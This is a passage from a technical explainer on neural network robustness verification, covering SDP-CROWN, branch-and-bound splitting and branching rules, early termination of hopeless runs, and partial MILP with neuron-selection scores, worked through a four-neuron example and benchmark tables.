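In all these tests the input region was a box, which limits each input separately. Semidefinite relaxations have a larger advantage when distance is Euclidean (the $\ell_2$ norm) and the region is therefore a ball. A ball limits the sum of the squared changes, which is a linear expression in the entries of the matrix.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the four-neuron example must satisfy $x_1^2+x_2^2\le1$. Then $\langle z_1^2\rangle+\langle z_2^2\rangle$ is at most 2 instead of 4, and the earlier calculation gives $a_1+a_2\le x_1+1$. Since $x_1\le1$, this bound is at most 2, which is the exact maximum of $a_1+a_2$. The triangles use only the range of each neuron's input, $[-\sqrt2,\sqrt2]$, and give the bound $x_1+\sqrt2$, which is at most about 2.41.

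The difference grows with the number of neurons. The smallest box around a ball of radius $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions has corners at distance $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the centre. Bound propagation computes linear bounds that hold over the whole box, including points up to $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball extends. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for one layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, bounding over the ball instead can tighten the constant term by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

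### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN makes this correction inside bound propagation. It keeps the slopes from the backward pass and replaces only the constant term. For a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at zero, any output weights $c$ and any slopes $g$, the new bound is

$$c\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\ge\;g\cdot z-\rho\,\big\|\min(c-g,\,g,\,0)\big\|_2,$$

where the minimum applies to each entry separately. To bound $a_1+a_2$ from above, take $c=(-1,-1)$ and $g=(-\frac12,-\frac12)$. The inputs $(z_1,z_2)$ lie in a ball of radius $\sqrt2$, and the vector inside the norm has length $\frac1{\sqrt2}$, so the constant is 1. Ordinary propagation adds up the sizes of the entries instead of taking the vector's length, and gets $\sqrt2$.

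Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from a semidefinite program, but the verifier never has to solve one. When the centre isn't zero, the formula has one extra parameter per layer. Any positive values give a valid bound, so the verifier can optimise these parameters together with the slopes.

They tested nine networks on 200 images each and gave the branch-and-bound methods 300 seconds. The table shows five of the networks, with Euclidean radii. The "Lipschitz" column shows results for a much simpler method, which limits how far the output can move by multiplying the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector across all layers.

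| Network | Neurons | Radius | Survived attack | Lipschitz | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, MLP | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 29% (0.02 s) | 36% (302 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| Digits, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 77% (1 s) | 0% (307 s) | 79.5% (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 36.5% (0.2 s) | 35.5% (63 s) | 42.5% (10 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 33% (0.3 s) | 3% (193 s) | 49.5% (16 s) |
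| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5% (1.2 s) | 5% (289 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |

On the large networks, β-CROWN starts from such loose bounds that five minutes of splitting achieves little. Adding cuts hardly helps, and GCP-CROWN reaches 6% on the last network. The simple Lipschitz method beats both there, so it is the stronger baseline for SDP-CROWN. Across all nine networks, SDP-CROWN proved 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points more than the Lipschitz method.

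On the small fully connected network, however, β-CROWN proved more than SDP-CROWN, and GCP-CROWN reached 41%. A full semidefinite relaxation proved 53%, almost all the images that survived the attack, in about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN therefore achieves only part of the precision of a full semidefinite relaxation, at least on the one network where Chiu and colleagues could run both.

They also retrained every network so that its output never changes by more than its input does. SDP-CROWN needs a ball around the values in each hidden layer, and it computes the ball's radius from the same product of stretching factors that the Lipschitz method uses. In an ordinary network this product can be very large, which would make the bounds loose. Retraining also reduced accuracy. The small digit classifier gets 79% of images right, while Dathathri and colleagues' fully connected digit classifiers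 get 93% to 98%. These results are therefore not evidence that SDP-CROWN works on verification-agnostic networks.

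## Branch-and-bound with a time limit

β-CROWN, which proved more images robust than SDP-FO, uses branch-and-bound. It splits a query that it can't prove into subproblems and bounds each one separately. The search is complete if it can run for long enough. In practice it runs under a time limit, so it also matters what an unfinished search is worth.

### The algorithm and its answer when stopped

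Suppose a verifier has to prove that $f$ stays below a threshold $c$. It keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original query, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and split it into parts that together cover it.
2. Compute an upper bound on $f$ for each part, using any sound bounding method.
3. Discard the parts whose bound is below $c$ and put the others on the list.
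4. Run the network on an input from each remaining part. If $f\ge c$ there, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. Bunel and colleagues state the algorithm for a minimum instead of a maximum and show that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of it. They also give a version that finds the extreme value to within a small tolerance. It replaces the fixed threshold with the best value found so far at any actual input, and stops when the bound is within the tolerance of that value.

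Suppose time runs out while some subproblems are still open. Every input in the region belongs to a discarded part or an open one. In the discarded parts $f$ is below $c$, and in each open part $f$ is at most that part's bound, which is at least $c$. The largest bound among the open subproblems is therefore an upper bound on $f$ over the whole region. This argument doesn't depend on when or why the search stopped, so a stopped search is a sound method of intermediate precision.

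To get the best bound at the time limit, a verifier should always split the open subproblem with the largest bound, because the overall bound can't fall until that one does. If the goal is only to prove the property, the order makes little difference, since the verifier has to close every subproblem anyway.

### Splitting the four-neuron example

At the root, the triangles give $f\le3.5$. Of this, 3 comes from $a_1+a_2$ and $\frac12$ from $a_3-a_4$.

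Splitting $a_3$ removes the second error. When $x_3\ge0$, $a_3$ equals $x_3$ and $a_4$ is at least $x_3$. When $x_3\le0$, $a_3$ is 0 and $a_4$ is at least 0. Either way $a_3-a_4\le0$, so both halves have a bound of 3, which proves $f<3.2$ with two leaves (subproblems that need no further splitting). Bound propagation has to choose a new lower slope for $a_4$ in each half, 1 in the first and 0 in the second. With the slope of $\frac12$ that was best at the root, the bound in both halves would stay at 3.5.

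Splitting $a_1$ is less useful at first. When $a_1$ is off, only $a_2\le2$ remains and the bound is 2.5. When $a_1$ is on,

$$a_1+a_2\;\le\;(x_1+x_2)+\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2}\;=\;1+\tfrac32x_1+\tfrac12x_2\;\le\;3,$$

so this half is still at 3.5. Splitting it again on $a_2$ gives $a_1+a_2=2x_1$ when $a_2$ is on and $a_1+a_2=x_1+x_2$ when it is off. Both are at most 2.

| Splits | Leaves | Worst bound |
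|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.5 |
| $a_3$ | 2 | 3 |
| $a_1$ | 2 | 3.5 |
| $a_1$, then $a_2$ where $a_1$ is on | 3 | 2.5 |
| As above, then $a_3$ in every leaf | 6 | 2 |

Three leaves prove $f<2.7$, and six prove $f<2.2$. For $f<2.7$, $a_3$ is the wrong variable to split first, even though splitting it gives the largest immediate gain. It leaves both halves with a bound of 3, and each half then needs the splits on $a_1$ and $a_2$, which makes six leaves instead of three. The table also shows that the bound need not fall steadily, since splitting only $a_1$ gives no improvement over the root.

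### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Halving the range of $x_1$ at 0 narrows the inputs of both $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the worst bound falls to about 3.17. Halving the range of $x_3$ at 0 makes both $a_3$ and $a_4$ stable. So an input split can tighten many neurons at once, but a neuron becomes exact only if its whole range lies on one side of zero.

Splitting input ranges works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. An image network has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel hardly changes anything. De Palma and colleagues cite Bunel and colleagues' finding that splitting neurons works better for convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons.

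Even with two inputs, splits parallel to the axes can fail. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use the network $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$, which computes the larger of two numbers in $[0,1]$, and try to prove that its output is at most 1. If a verifier halves the range of $x$ towards 1 $n$ times, the bound for the last piece is

$$1+\frac{1}{2^n+1}.$$

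This comes close to 1 but never reaches it. A threshold of 1.01 would avoid this problem. Splitting along the diagonal $y=x$ finishes the proof with two subproblems, because the output is $y$ on one side and $x$ on the other.

The verifier DCut makes diagonal cuts of this kind. It picks an unstable neuron and finds one linear function of the inputs that lies below the neuron's input and one that lies above. It then splits the region along the hyperplanes where these functions are zero. For a neuron in the first layer, the two functions are the same, so the split gives two parts. For deeper neurons, they differ, which leaves a third part where the neuron may still be on or off. DCut also changes the coordinates so that one side of a box lies along the cut, which lets it use ordinary bound propagation. It needs an LP solver to find the new box, but these linear programs contain only the input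 variables.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that halves input ranges, on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.53% of the queries, and sometimes far fewer. On one query, it proved the property with 64 leaves, while ReluVal used 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.58% of the queries because of the time it spends in the LP solver. Most of the queries in the test were easy. DCut finished about 91% of all queries in under 10 seconds, averaging 0.69 seconds on those. The test doesn't show whether the cuts would save time on harder queries or against a newer verifier.

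### Split constraints in bound propagation

When a subproblem fixes a neuron as on, the neuron's ReLU becomes linear and bound propagation no longer needs a triangle relaxation for it. The subproblem also excludes all network inputs that make the neuron's pre-activation value negative. Ordinary propagation does not use this restriction, because its last step optimises over the whole input box.

No leaf in the example needed this fact, but a lower bound on $f$ does. At the root, the lower faces give $a_1\ge0$ and $a_2\ge0$, and $a_3-a_4$ is at least $-0.5$, so $f\ge-0.5$. In the subproblem where $a_1$ is on, propagation replaces $a_1$ with $x_1+x_2$, which can be as low as $-2$ in the box. The split therefore worsens the lower bound from $-0.5$ to $-2.5$.

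β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier $\beta\ge0$ for each split neuron, in the same way as INVPROP handles the output constraint. Since $x_1+x_2\ge0$ in this subproblem, subtracting $\beta(x_1+x_2)$ from $f$ can only lower it:

$$f\;\ge\;f-\beta(x_1+x_2)\;\ge\;(1-\beta)(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac12.$$

With $\beta=1$, the bound is $-0.5$ again. For an upper bound, the verifier adds the term instead, and for a neuron that is off, it reverses the sign. In a deep network, the backward pass only adds $\beta$ to one coefficient when it reaches the split neuron, so split constraints need hardly any extra computation. Gradient steps adjust the multipliers together with the slopes.

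This design suits GPUs because all subproblems share the same network and sequence of operations, and differ only in their ranges, slopes and multipliers, so one GPU can bound a whole batch in parallel. With its developers' settings, which Liao and colleagues also used, α,β-CROWN processes 1,024 subproblems at a time on a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, and 512 on CNN-B-Adv. A search that splits every subproblem in two reaches 1,024 subproblems after ten levels.

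With β-CROWN, a subproblem's bound is sure to be at least as tight as that of the problem it came from only if the optimiser gets far enough, although De Palma and colleagues describe this as guaranteed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, checked the search trees that α,β-CROWN produced on five networks. The bound got no worse in at least 99.7% of splits on each of four networks, and in 96.6% on the fifth. They attribute the exceptions to the slopes, which the verifier chooses anew in each subproblem. When a bound does get worse, the verifier can keep the earlier one, which also holds for the smaller region.

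### Choosing the neuron to split

The ideal rule would try every unstable neuron, bound both halves, and pick the best. This takes too long for a network with thousands of neurons, so most verifiers estimate the gain instead.

BaBSR, the rule by Bunel and colleagues, uses numbers that the verifier has already computed. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, explain that the dual form of the bound is a sum with one term per neuron, and that a neuron's term shows how much its relaxation contributes. Let $r=u/(u-l)$ be the slope of a neuron's upper line, $b$ the constant in its weighted sum, and $\lambda$ the coefficient with which it enters the bound, with a positive sign if the bound uses the upper line. In the form Liao and colleagues give, the score is

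$$\big|\,r\,l\max(\lambda,0)+\max(0,\lambda b)-r\lambda b\,\big|.$$

Without a constant, only the first term remains, and its size is the neuron's weight in the bound times $-ul/(u-l)$, the widest gap in the neuron's triangle relaxation. The other terms compare how much of the constant passes through the relaxation with how much passes through the real neuron.

In the four-neuron example, $a_1$ and $a_2$ score 1, $a_3$ scores $\frac12$, and $a_4$ scores 0 because the bound uses its lower line. BaBSR therefore splits $a_1$ or $a_2$ first. This is the right choice for proving $f<2.7$, but for $f<3.2$ it produces three leaves when two are enough.

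FSB, the rule by De Palma and colleagues, uses one-step lookahead. It combines a quick-to-compute score, which differs from BaBSR's only in how it treats the constant, with fast bounds on the halves that a candidate split would produce. A lookahead rule that scores each split by its worse half would choose $a_3$, because splitting $a_1$ gains nothing by that measure. Choosing $a_3$ proves $f<3.2$ with two leaves but needs six for $f<2.7$, so on this network each rule does better on one of the two bounds.

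Fukuda and colleagues apply the BaBSR idea to global robustness, which requires nearby inputs anywhere in a large region to give similar outputs. They run two copies of the network and split on the sign of the difference between corresponding neurons. The neurons themselves stay relaxed, so the search is incomplete even without a time limit.

### Using the input where the bound fails

When a linear bound fails to prove the property, there is an input at which it fails by the most. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) presents DRG-BaB, a method that uses this input to choose the next split. When the input region is a box, this input is easy to find, because each coordinate goes to one end of its range depending on the sign of its coefficient. The verifier then runs the network on this input. If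 the output violates the property, the search is over. If not, the relaxation must be too loose at this point.

DRG-BaB then scores each neuron by multiplying its coefficient in the bound by the gap between its upper line and its true output at this input. Neurons that enter the bound through their lower line score 0, because the optimiser can still adjust that line, whereas only splitting or tighter input bounds can move the upper line.

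To motivate the rule, Li and colleagues compare two neurons with equal weights. The first has the range $[-2,18]$ and a gap of 1 at the failing input, and the second has the range $[-4,4]$ and a gap of 2. A rule that prefers wide ranges would split the first neuron, although the second causes more of the error. This is a fair objection to choosing by width, but not to BaBSR. The widest gaps in the two triangles are 1.8 and 2, so BaBSR would also choose the second neuron if neither has a constant term.

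The rule was built into α,β-CROWN and tested on three CIFAR-10 networks and one digit classifier. The table gives the mean number of subproblems and the mean time per query.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
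| Digits, ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

DRG-BaB did better than BaBSR on two of the networks and worse on the other two. Li and colleagues treat FSB as a reference point rather than a competitor because it does more work per split, but FSB still needed the fewest subproblems on all four networks and the least time on three. DRG-BaB had a lower median time than FSB on every network. The means depend mostly on a few very hard queries, which are the ones that run into a time limit. FSB also timed out slightly less often on two of the networks (2% against 4% on Wide, and 3% against 4% on Base).

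In another of their experiments, replacing the coefficients from the relaxation with the real network's gradient at the failing input raised the mean number of subproblems on the Deep network from 8 to 310,939. The gradient is zero for every neuron that is off at that input, even if that neuron's relaxation is causing the failure. The exact location of the input mattered much less on this network. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the box instead of at the failing input raised the mean only from 8 to 11, although on the Wide network it rose from 52,884 to 79,847.

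### Skipping levels and clipping ranges

Better branching rules are meant to shrink the tree. Ren and colleagues instead keep the usual rule and skip some of the bound computations. Along any path down the tree, the bound usually improves until the subproblem is proven. An ordinary search computes the bound at every level, although the proof uses only the proven subproblem at the end of the path.

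The verifier BMiner fixes several neurons at once to jump down a path in the branch-and-bound tree. One version jumps 1, 2, 4, 8 and more levels until it reaches a subproblem it can prove, then searches backwards for the highest provable one on the path. The other version fits a straight line to the bounds seen so far and jumps to the level where the line crosses the threshold. For example, if the root misses the threshold by 0.5 and the subproblem four levels down misses it by 0.3, it tries level 10 next. BMiner must then handle the branches that leave the path, so that the proof covers every case.

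For $f<2.7$ in the four-neuron example, a jump of two levels goes straight to the case where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both on. The verifier never bounds the case "$a_1$ on" by itself, so it computes four bounds instead of five. Extrapolating in a straight line from the first two levels would not have led to this jump, because the bound is 3.5 at both.

The test used 500 queries, 100 for each of two digit classifiers and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The straight-line version took on average 17.0% to 29.2% less time than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. In the worst case it was 16.7% slower, because it had jumped too far and had to search back. The doubling version took only about 4% less time. The straight-line version raised the number of properties proved from 364 to 373. α,β-CROWN found 7 counterexamples and BMiner found 12. Oliva, which steers its search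 towards violations, found 44 but proved only 284 properties.

Ren and colleagues ran these tests on a machine with eight processor cores and mention no GPU. The gain could be smaller on a GPU, since processing a skipped subproblem in a batch with others might have added almost no time.

Clipping also reduces the work. Each open subproblem has linear constraints, from its splits and from the assumption that it contains a counterexample, and the verifier can use them to shrink the input ranges before it splits again. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) brings this idea into branch-and-bound. In the four-neuron example, it would reduce the proof of $f<2.2$ from six leaves to three. After the splits on $a_1$ and $a_2$, all three leaves have $a_1+a_2\le2$, so a counterexample needs $a_3-a_4\ge0.2$. Repeatedly narrowing the range of $x_3$ rules this out, as it did with the joint constraint on $a_1$ and $a_2$,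 so the verifier doesn't need to split $a_3$. In a large network, clipping would more often just make the next split more effective.

### What more time buys

If a proof requires splitting $k$ neurons in every combination, it needs $2^k$ subproblems, but the number a verifier can process grows only linearly with time. Doubling the time limit therefore allows one more level of splits, and raising it from 10 seconds to 2,000 allows between seven and eight more levels. This model is pessimistic because real searches close many branches early, but it fits the hard queries in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

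The table shows the percentage of the first 100 test images that α,β-CROWN left undecided for each of seven networks under three time limits. The digit classifiers are named by their layers, so 5×100 has five layers of 100 neurons each.

| Network | ReLUs | 10 s | 30 s | 2,000 s | Mean time at 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5×100 | 500 | 57% | 55% | 50% | 1,026 s |
| Digits, 5×200 | 1,000 | 50% | 47% | 46% | 930 s |
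| Digits, 8×100 | 800 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 1,163 s |
| Digits, 8×200 | 1,600 | 56% | 55% | 54% | 1,083 s |
| Digits, 6×500 | 3,000 | 53% | 51% | 50% | 1,002 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 28% | 22% | 20% | 373 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 107,496 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 s |

(For 8×100, another table in the paper gives a mean time of 930 seconds. That can't be right, because 58 images at 2,000 seconds each already average 1,160.)

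Across the first six networks, the verifier left 307 of 600 images undecided after 10 seconds, 288 after 30 seconds and 278 after 2,000 seconds. It settled 19 images in the extra 20 seconds and only 10 more in the next 1,970, none of them on 8×100. The ResNet, which had been trained to be easy to verify, needed no extra time.

The verifier spent almost all its time on images it never settled. On 5×100, it ran for the full 2,000 seconds on half the images, which accounts for 1,000 of the average 1,026 seconds. On each of the other four digit classifiers, the settled images account for at most 10 seconds of the average.

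Other complete verifiers also timed out on many images. Liao and colleagues gave three of them 10,000 seconds per image on the 5×100 network, where α,β-CROWN had proved 40% of the images robust. Marabou proved 28%, a full MILP encoding 40%, and nnenum, which refines its relaxation step by step, 49%. Each averaged at least 4,995 seconds per image.

These figures come from a paper that proposes a rival method, and were obtained with settings that the developers of α,β-CROWN had published for the same networks. The five digit classifiers were also chosen because they are hard. The flat response to time is therefore good evidence about queries of this kind, but little evidence of how common they are.

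### Ending hopeless runs early

A verifier that spends most of its time on queries it never finishes could save much of that time by recognising them early. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a classifier to do this. Every 10 seconds, it predicts whether the verifier will settle the query within the 600-second limit. If it is at least 99% confident that the verifier won't, it ends the run and reports the query as undecided. Some properties that the verifier would have proved may therefore be left undecided, but stopping early can't produce a false proof.

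The classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Some of its inputs are fixed at the start, such as the number of unstable neurons, the initial bounds, and how close an attack came to changing the predicted class. Others describe the progress of the search, including the current bounds, the depth of the search tree, and the fraction of branches already proven.

Kaulen and colleagues tested three verifiers on up to 11 benchmarks. Ending runs early reduced the total time by an average of 64% across the combinations of verifier and benchmark tested. The table shows some of the results for α,β-CROWN, with times in GPU-hours.

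| Benchmark | Queries | Settled, full runs | Settled, ended early | Time, full runs | Time, ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 500 | 251 | 251 | 41.9 | 1.9 |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 | 192 | 51.7 | 2.5 |
| Oval21 | 500 | 210 | 207 | 50.5 | 7.6 |
| ResNet 2B | 703 | 619 | 619 | 15.2 | 4.3 |
| Conv Small | 980 | 979 | 969 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Across all 11 benchmarks, the total time for α,β-CROWN fell from about 326 GPU-hours to 71, but it no longer settled 17 of the 5,785 queries it had settled before. Ten of the 17 were on Conv Small, where only one query had originally timed out, so the classifier had almost no examples of timeouts to learn from and there was little time to save.

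The savings exclude the large amount of computing time needed to train the classifier, which requires first running the verifier up to its full limit on many queries from the same benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues trained each classifier on four fifths of the benchmark's queries, tested it on the remaining fifth, and simulated the early stops on recorded runs. The method therefore saves time overall when many more queries about the same network are still to come. For a new network, a short fixed limit is simpler. On the hard networks above, stopping every run after 30 seconds would have lost the results for 10 of the 600 images, and another method could take over the undecided ones, as in Liao and colleagues' verifier, Hybrid MILP.

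## Exact treatment of a few selected neurons

Hybrid MILP runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then passes the undecided queries to a partial MILP. The partial MILP uses binary variables for a few selected neurons and the triangle relaxation for the rest.

### Bounding one layer after another

Suppose the verifier can afford to treat $K$ neurons exactly in any one problem. The algorithm that Liao and colleagues use goes through the network layer by layer:

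1. Bound the first hidden layer by interval arithmetic, which is exact there.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, select the $K$ unstable neurons in earlier layers that matter most for it.
3. Maximise and minimise this neuron's input with a MILP solver, treating the selected neurons exactly and the others with triangles.
4. Use the results as $l$ and $u$ for this neuron from then on, and continue until the output.

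Each neuron gets its own selection of neurons to treat exactly. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other's bounds, so the solver can work on many of them in parallel.

The fourth step recovers some of the precision lost by keeping $K$ small. Suppose a further ReLU took $f-2.7$ as its input in the four-neuron example. With triangles alone, the verifier can only bound $f$ between $-0.5$ and 3.5, so this ReLU would be unstable. If the verifier treats $a_1$ and $a_2$ exactly, it finds $f\le2.5$, so the new ReLU is always off and later problems need neither a triangle nor a whole-number variable for it. On the 5×100 digit classifier, Liao and colleagues found much tighter bounds on the third layer when they computed the second layer's bounds with partial MILP instead of an LP.

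### The worst case

A MILP with $K$ on/off variables never requires solving more than $2^K$ linear programs, one for each on/off pattern. For a network with $N$ neurons, the total work is therefore at most on the order of

$$N\cdot2^K\cdot\mathrm{LP}(N),$$

where $\mathrm{LP}(N)$ is the time for one linear program with $N$ variables. For a single exact MILP, the exponent is the number of unstable neurons, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes for the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. With 100 unstable neurons and $K=20$, the worst case falls from $2^{100}$ linear programs to about a million for each bound.

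The exact MILP eventually finds the true extreme value, while a partial MILP with fixed $K$ may give a loose bound however long it runs. If $K$ is large enough to include every unstable neuron, the procedure becomes the exact layer-by-layer bounding that *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes, and its running time is again exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

Solvers rarely come close to the worst case. Liao and colleagues report an average of 0.41 seconds per call for one image on the 5×100 network, although some of those calls had 48 on/off variables.

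### Which neurons help in the four-neuron example

| Neurons treated exactly | Bound on $f$ |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_4$ alone | 3.5 |
| $a_3$ | 3 |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 2.5 |
| $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ | 2 |

If $a_3$ is exact, it equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$. The triangle already forces $a_4$ to be at least this large, so $a_3-a_4$ can't be positive. Making $a_4$ exact instead gains nothing, because the solver makes $a_4$ as small as possible and the smallest value the triangle allows is already the correct one.

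Treating $a_1$ alone exactly doesn't help because the solver can move to $x_1=x_2=1$. There $a_1$ has its correct value of 2, but the triangle still allows $a_2=1$, although its true value is 0. If $a_2$ is the exact neuron instead, the solver can exploit the error in $a_1$ in the same way at $x_2=-1$. Ruling out both points requires treating both neurons exactly.

### Ranking by weight and range

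A verifier can't try every set of $K$ neurons, so it needs a score to choose which neurons to treat exactly. *Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) ranks the neurons of a fully connected layer by the width of their range times their weight in the next layer, and those of a convolutional layer by the width alone. The paper's program, LayR, selects 20% of the neurons in each fully connected layer and 0.05% of those in each convolutional layer. To keep the problems small, it encodes only the last two or three layers before the neuron it is bounding and represents everything earlier by ranges. This is sound but loses dependencies that go further back.

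LayR also handles sigmoid and tanh. It cuts a neuron's range into pieces, relaxes each piece separately, and uses integer variables to choose between them. More pieces give a closer fit. When ranking neurons, LayR divides the width of a neuron's range by the number of pieces it already has.

On a digit classifier with 21,262 neurons, LayR narrowed the range of the correct class's score by 57% to 80% for four images, compared with the fast method it started from. This took four to five hours per image. On a network with 87,394 neurons, it narrowed the range by only 2% to 4% in two to three hours. Huang and colleagues did not count how many properties LayR proved.

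They also doubted their ranking. On one network, every pass took about the same time, although later passes added more whole-number variables. They suspected that the solver was removing most of these variables before its search, which would mean that the ranking had missed the important neurons.

### Scores from branching rules and from the LP solution

Liao and colleagues took two other scores from the branching rules BaBSR and FSB. Neither uses the point where the relaxed problem reaches its maximum.

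*Solution-aware scoring* (SAS) does use this point. To bound a neuron from above, the verifier first solves the LP with triangles for all unstable neurons. In the LP's solution, an earlier neuron has some input $x^*$ and some output $y^*$, which may differ from the correct output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x^*)$. If this neuron is in the preceding layer and has weight $w$, its score is

$$w\,\big(y^*-\mathrm{ReLU}(x^*)\big).$$

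If $w$ is negative, the LP makes $y^*$ as small as the triangle allows, which is the correct output, so the score is 0. One LP therefore scores every neuron for this target. DRG-BaB, the branching rule that uses the failing input, is based on nearly the same idea but takes its gaps from a real run of the network.

Treating a single neuron exactly lowers the bound by at most that neuron's score. Changing only this neuron's output in the LP's solution, from $y^*$ to the correct value, gives a point that satisfies all the constraints of the problem in which this neuron is exact. The target's value at this point is lower than at the LP's solution by exactly the score. The maximum of the new problem is at least this value, so the bound can't fall by more than the score. If the score is 0, treating only that neuron exactly doesn't improve the bound.

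For neurons two layers back, SAS follows the correction through the layer in between. Suppose that neuron $a$ feeds neuron $b$, and that $b$ has a negative weight in the target. The LP then gives $b$ its correct output, so $b$ passes on a small change in full if it is on and not at all if it is off. SAS takes $b$'s state from the LP's solution. The BaBSR and FSB scores are instead computed as if $b$ always passed on a fraction $u/(u-l)$ of the change, so they can overestimate or underestimate the gain.

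Liao and colleagues claim that SAS never underestimates the gain in the two-layer case either, but their proof changes the values of the neurons in between without checking that they stay within their computed ranges. If partial MILP has made these ranges tighter than the LP alone would, the true gain can exceed the score. The verifier can then select neurons poorly, but it won't prove anything false, because the bound is valid for any selection.

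### Why single-neuron scores can mislead

In the four-neuron example, the LP reaches 3.5 at $x_1=1$ and $x_3=0$, with any value of $x_2$. LP solvers usually return a corner of the set of solutions, so suppose $x_2=1$. The LP's outputs for $a_1$ to $a_4$ are then 2, 1, $\frac12$ and 0, while the correct outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The scores are 0, 1, $\frac12$ and 0. With $K=1$, SAS selects $a_2$ and the bound stays at 3.5, although selecting $a_3$ would have lowered it to 3.

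The score of 1 for $a_2$ is still a correct upper limit on its gain. The score of 0 for $a_1$ is more misleading, because once $a_2$ is exact, also treating $a_1$ exactly lowers the bound from 3.5 to 2.5. The guarantee covers neurons only one at a time, not in pairs.

The other rules happen to do better here. Weight times range gives scores of 4, 4, 2 and 2, and BaBSR gives 1, 1, $\frac12$ and 0. Where two neurons tie, the table shows both possible bounds.

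| $K$ | Weight times range | BaBSR score | SAS | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 or 2.5 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 |

Scoring again after each selection would solve this problem. With $a_2$ exact, the solver's maximum moves to $x_2=-1$, where $a_1$ scores 1 and is selected next. But each new round of scoring requires solving another MILP. Liao and colleagues say that a 2023 verifier by Afzal and colleagues, which adds exact neurons in rounds, handles only networks of about 500 neurons.

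On a real network, SAS did best. Liao and colleagues compared the rules on CNN-B-Adv, the CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, by measuring the average width of the ranges in its fourth layer. For one image, SAS with 10 exact neurons matched the FSB score with 22, and SAS with 4 matched weight times range with 24. For a second image, FSB needed about three times as many neurons as SAS.

The running-time advantage over FSB was smaller. Many of the extra neurons FSB selected were irrelevant to the bound, but they added little to the solving time. Liao and colleagues applied weight times range only to the layer just before the target, whereas LayR selects neurons in every layer it encodes, so their experiment isn't quite a test of LayR either.

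A good rule for selecting neurons isn't necessarily a good rule for ordering them. A MILP solver runs its own branch-and-bound search over the on/off variables, and Liao and colleagues tried fixing the order in which it splits them. With 45 neurons selected by SAS, the solver took 252 seconds with its own order, 251 with the order from the branching score, and 448 with the order from SAS. They explain that SAS scores are accurate only near the LP's solution, while the search also reaches branches far from it.

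### How many neurons to select

The next table shows how the running time and the average width of the ranges in the third layer change with $K$. It covers one image on the 5×100 network, with SAS selecting neurons from the two preceding layers.

| Neurons treated exactly | Time | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 5 | 15.7 s | 1.53 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 15 | 24.5 s | 1.25 |
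| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 24 | 70.8 s | 1.08 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| All 116 | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Treating 24 neurons exactly achieves 79% of the narrowing that treating all 116 exactly would give, in about 2% of the time. Up to about 20 neurons, the solver avoids most of the $2^K$ patterns and the time rises slowly. Beyond that, the time rises steeply. Treating 29 neurons exactly takes five times as long as treating 24, and the resulting ranges are only 7% narrower.

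One could instead treat every neuron exactly and stop the solver early, since a stopped MILP solver still has a valid bound. Liao and colleagues tried this on a deeper layer, with the same earlier bounds for both methods. Partial MILP with six exact neurons reached an average width of 2.80 in 21 seconds, and the full MILP needed 407 seconds for the same width. After 606 seconds, the full MILP was at 2.74, still wider than the 2.69 that partial MILP reached with eight neurons in 27 seconds. (They describe this as layer 7 of their smallest network, which has only five hidden layers, so the figures may belong to a different one.)

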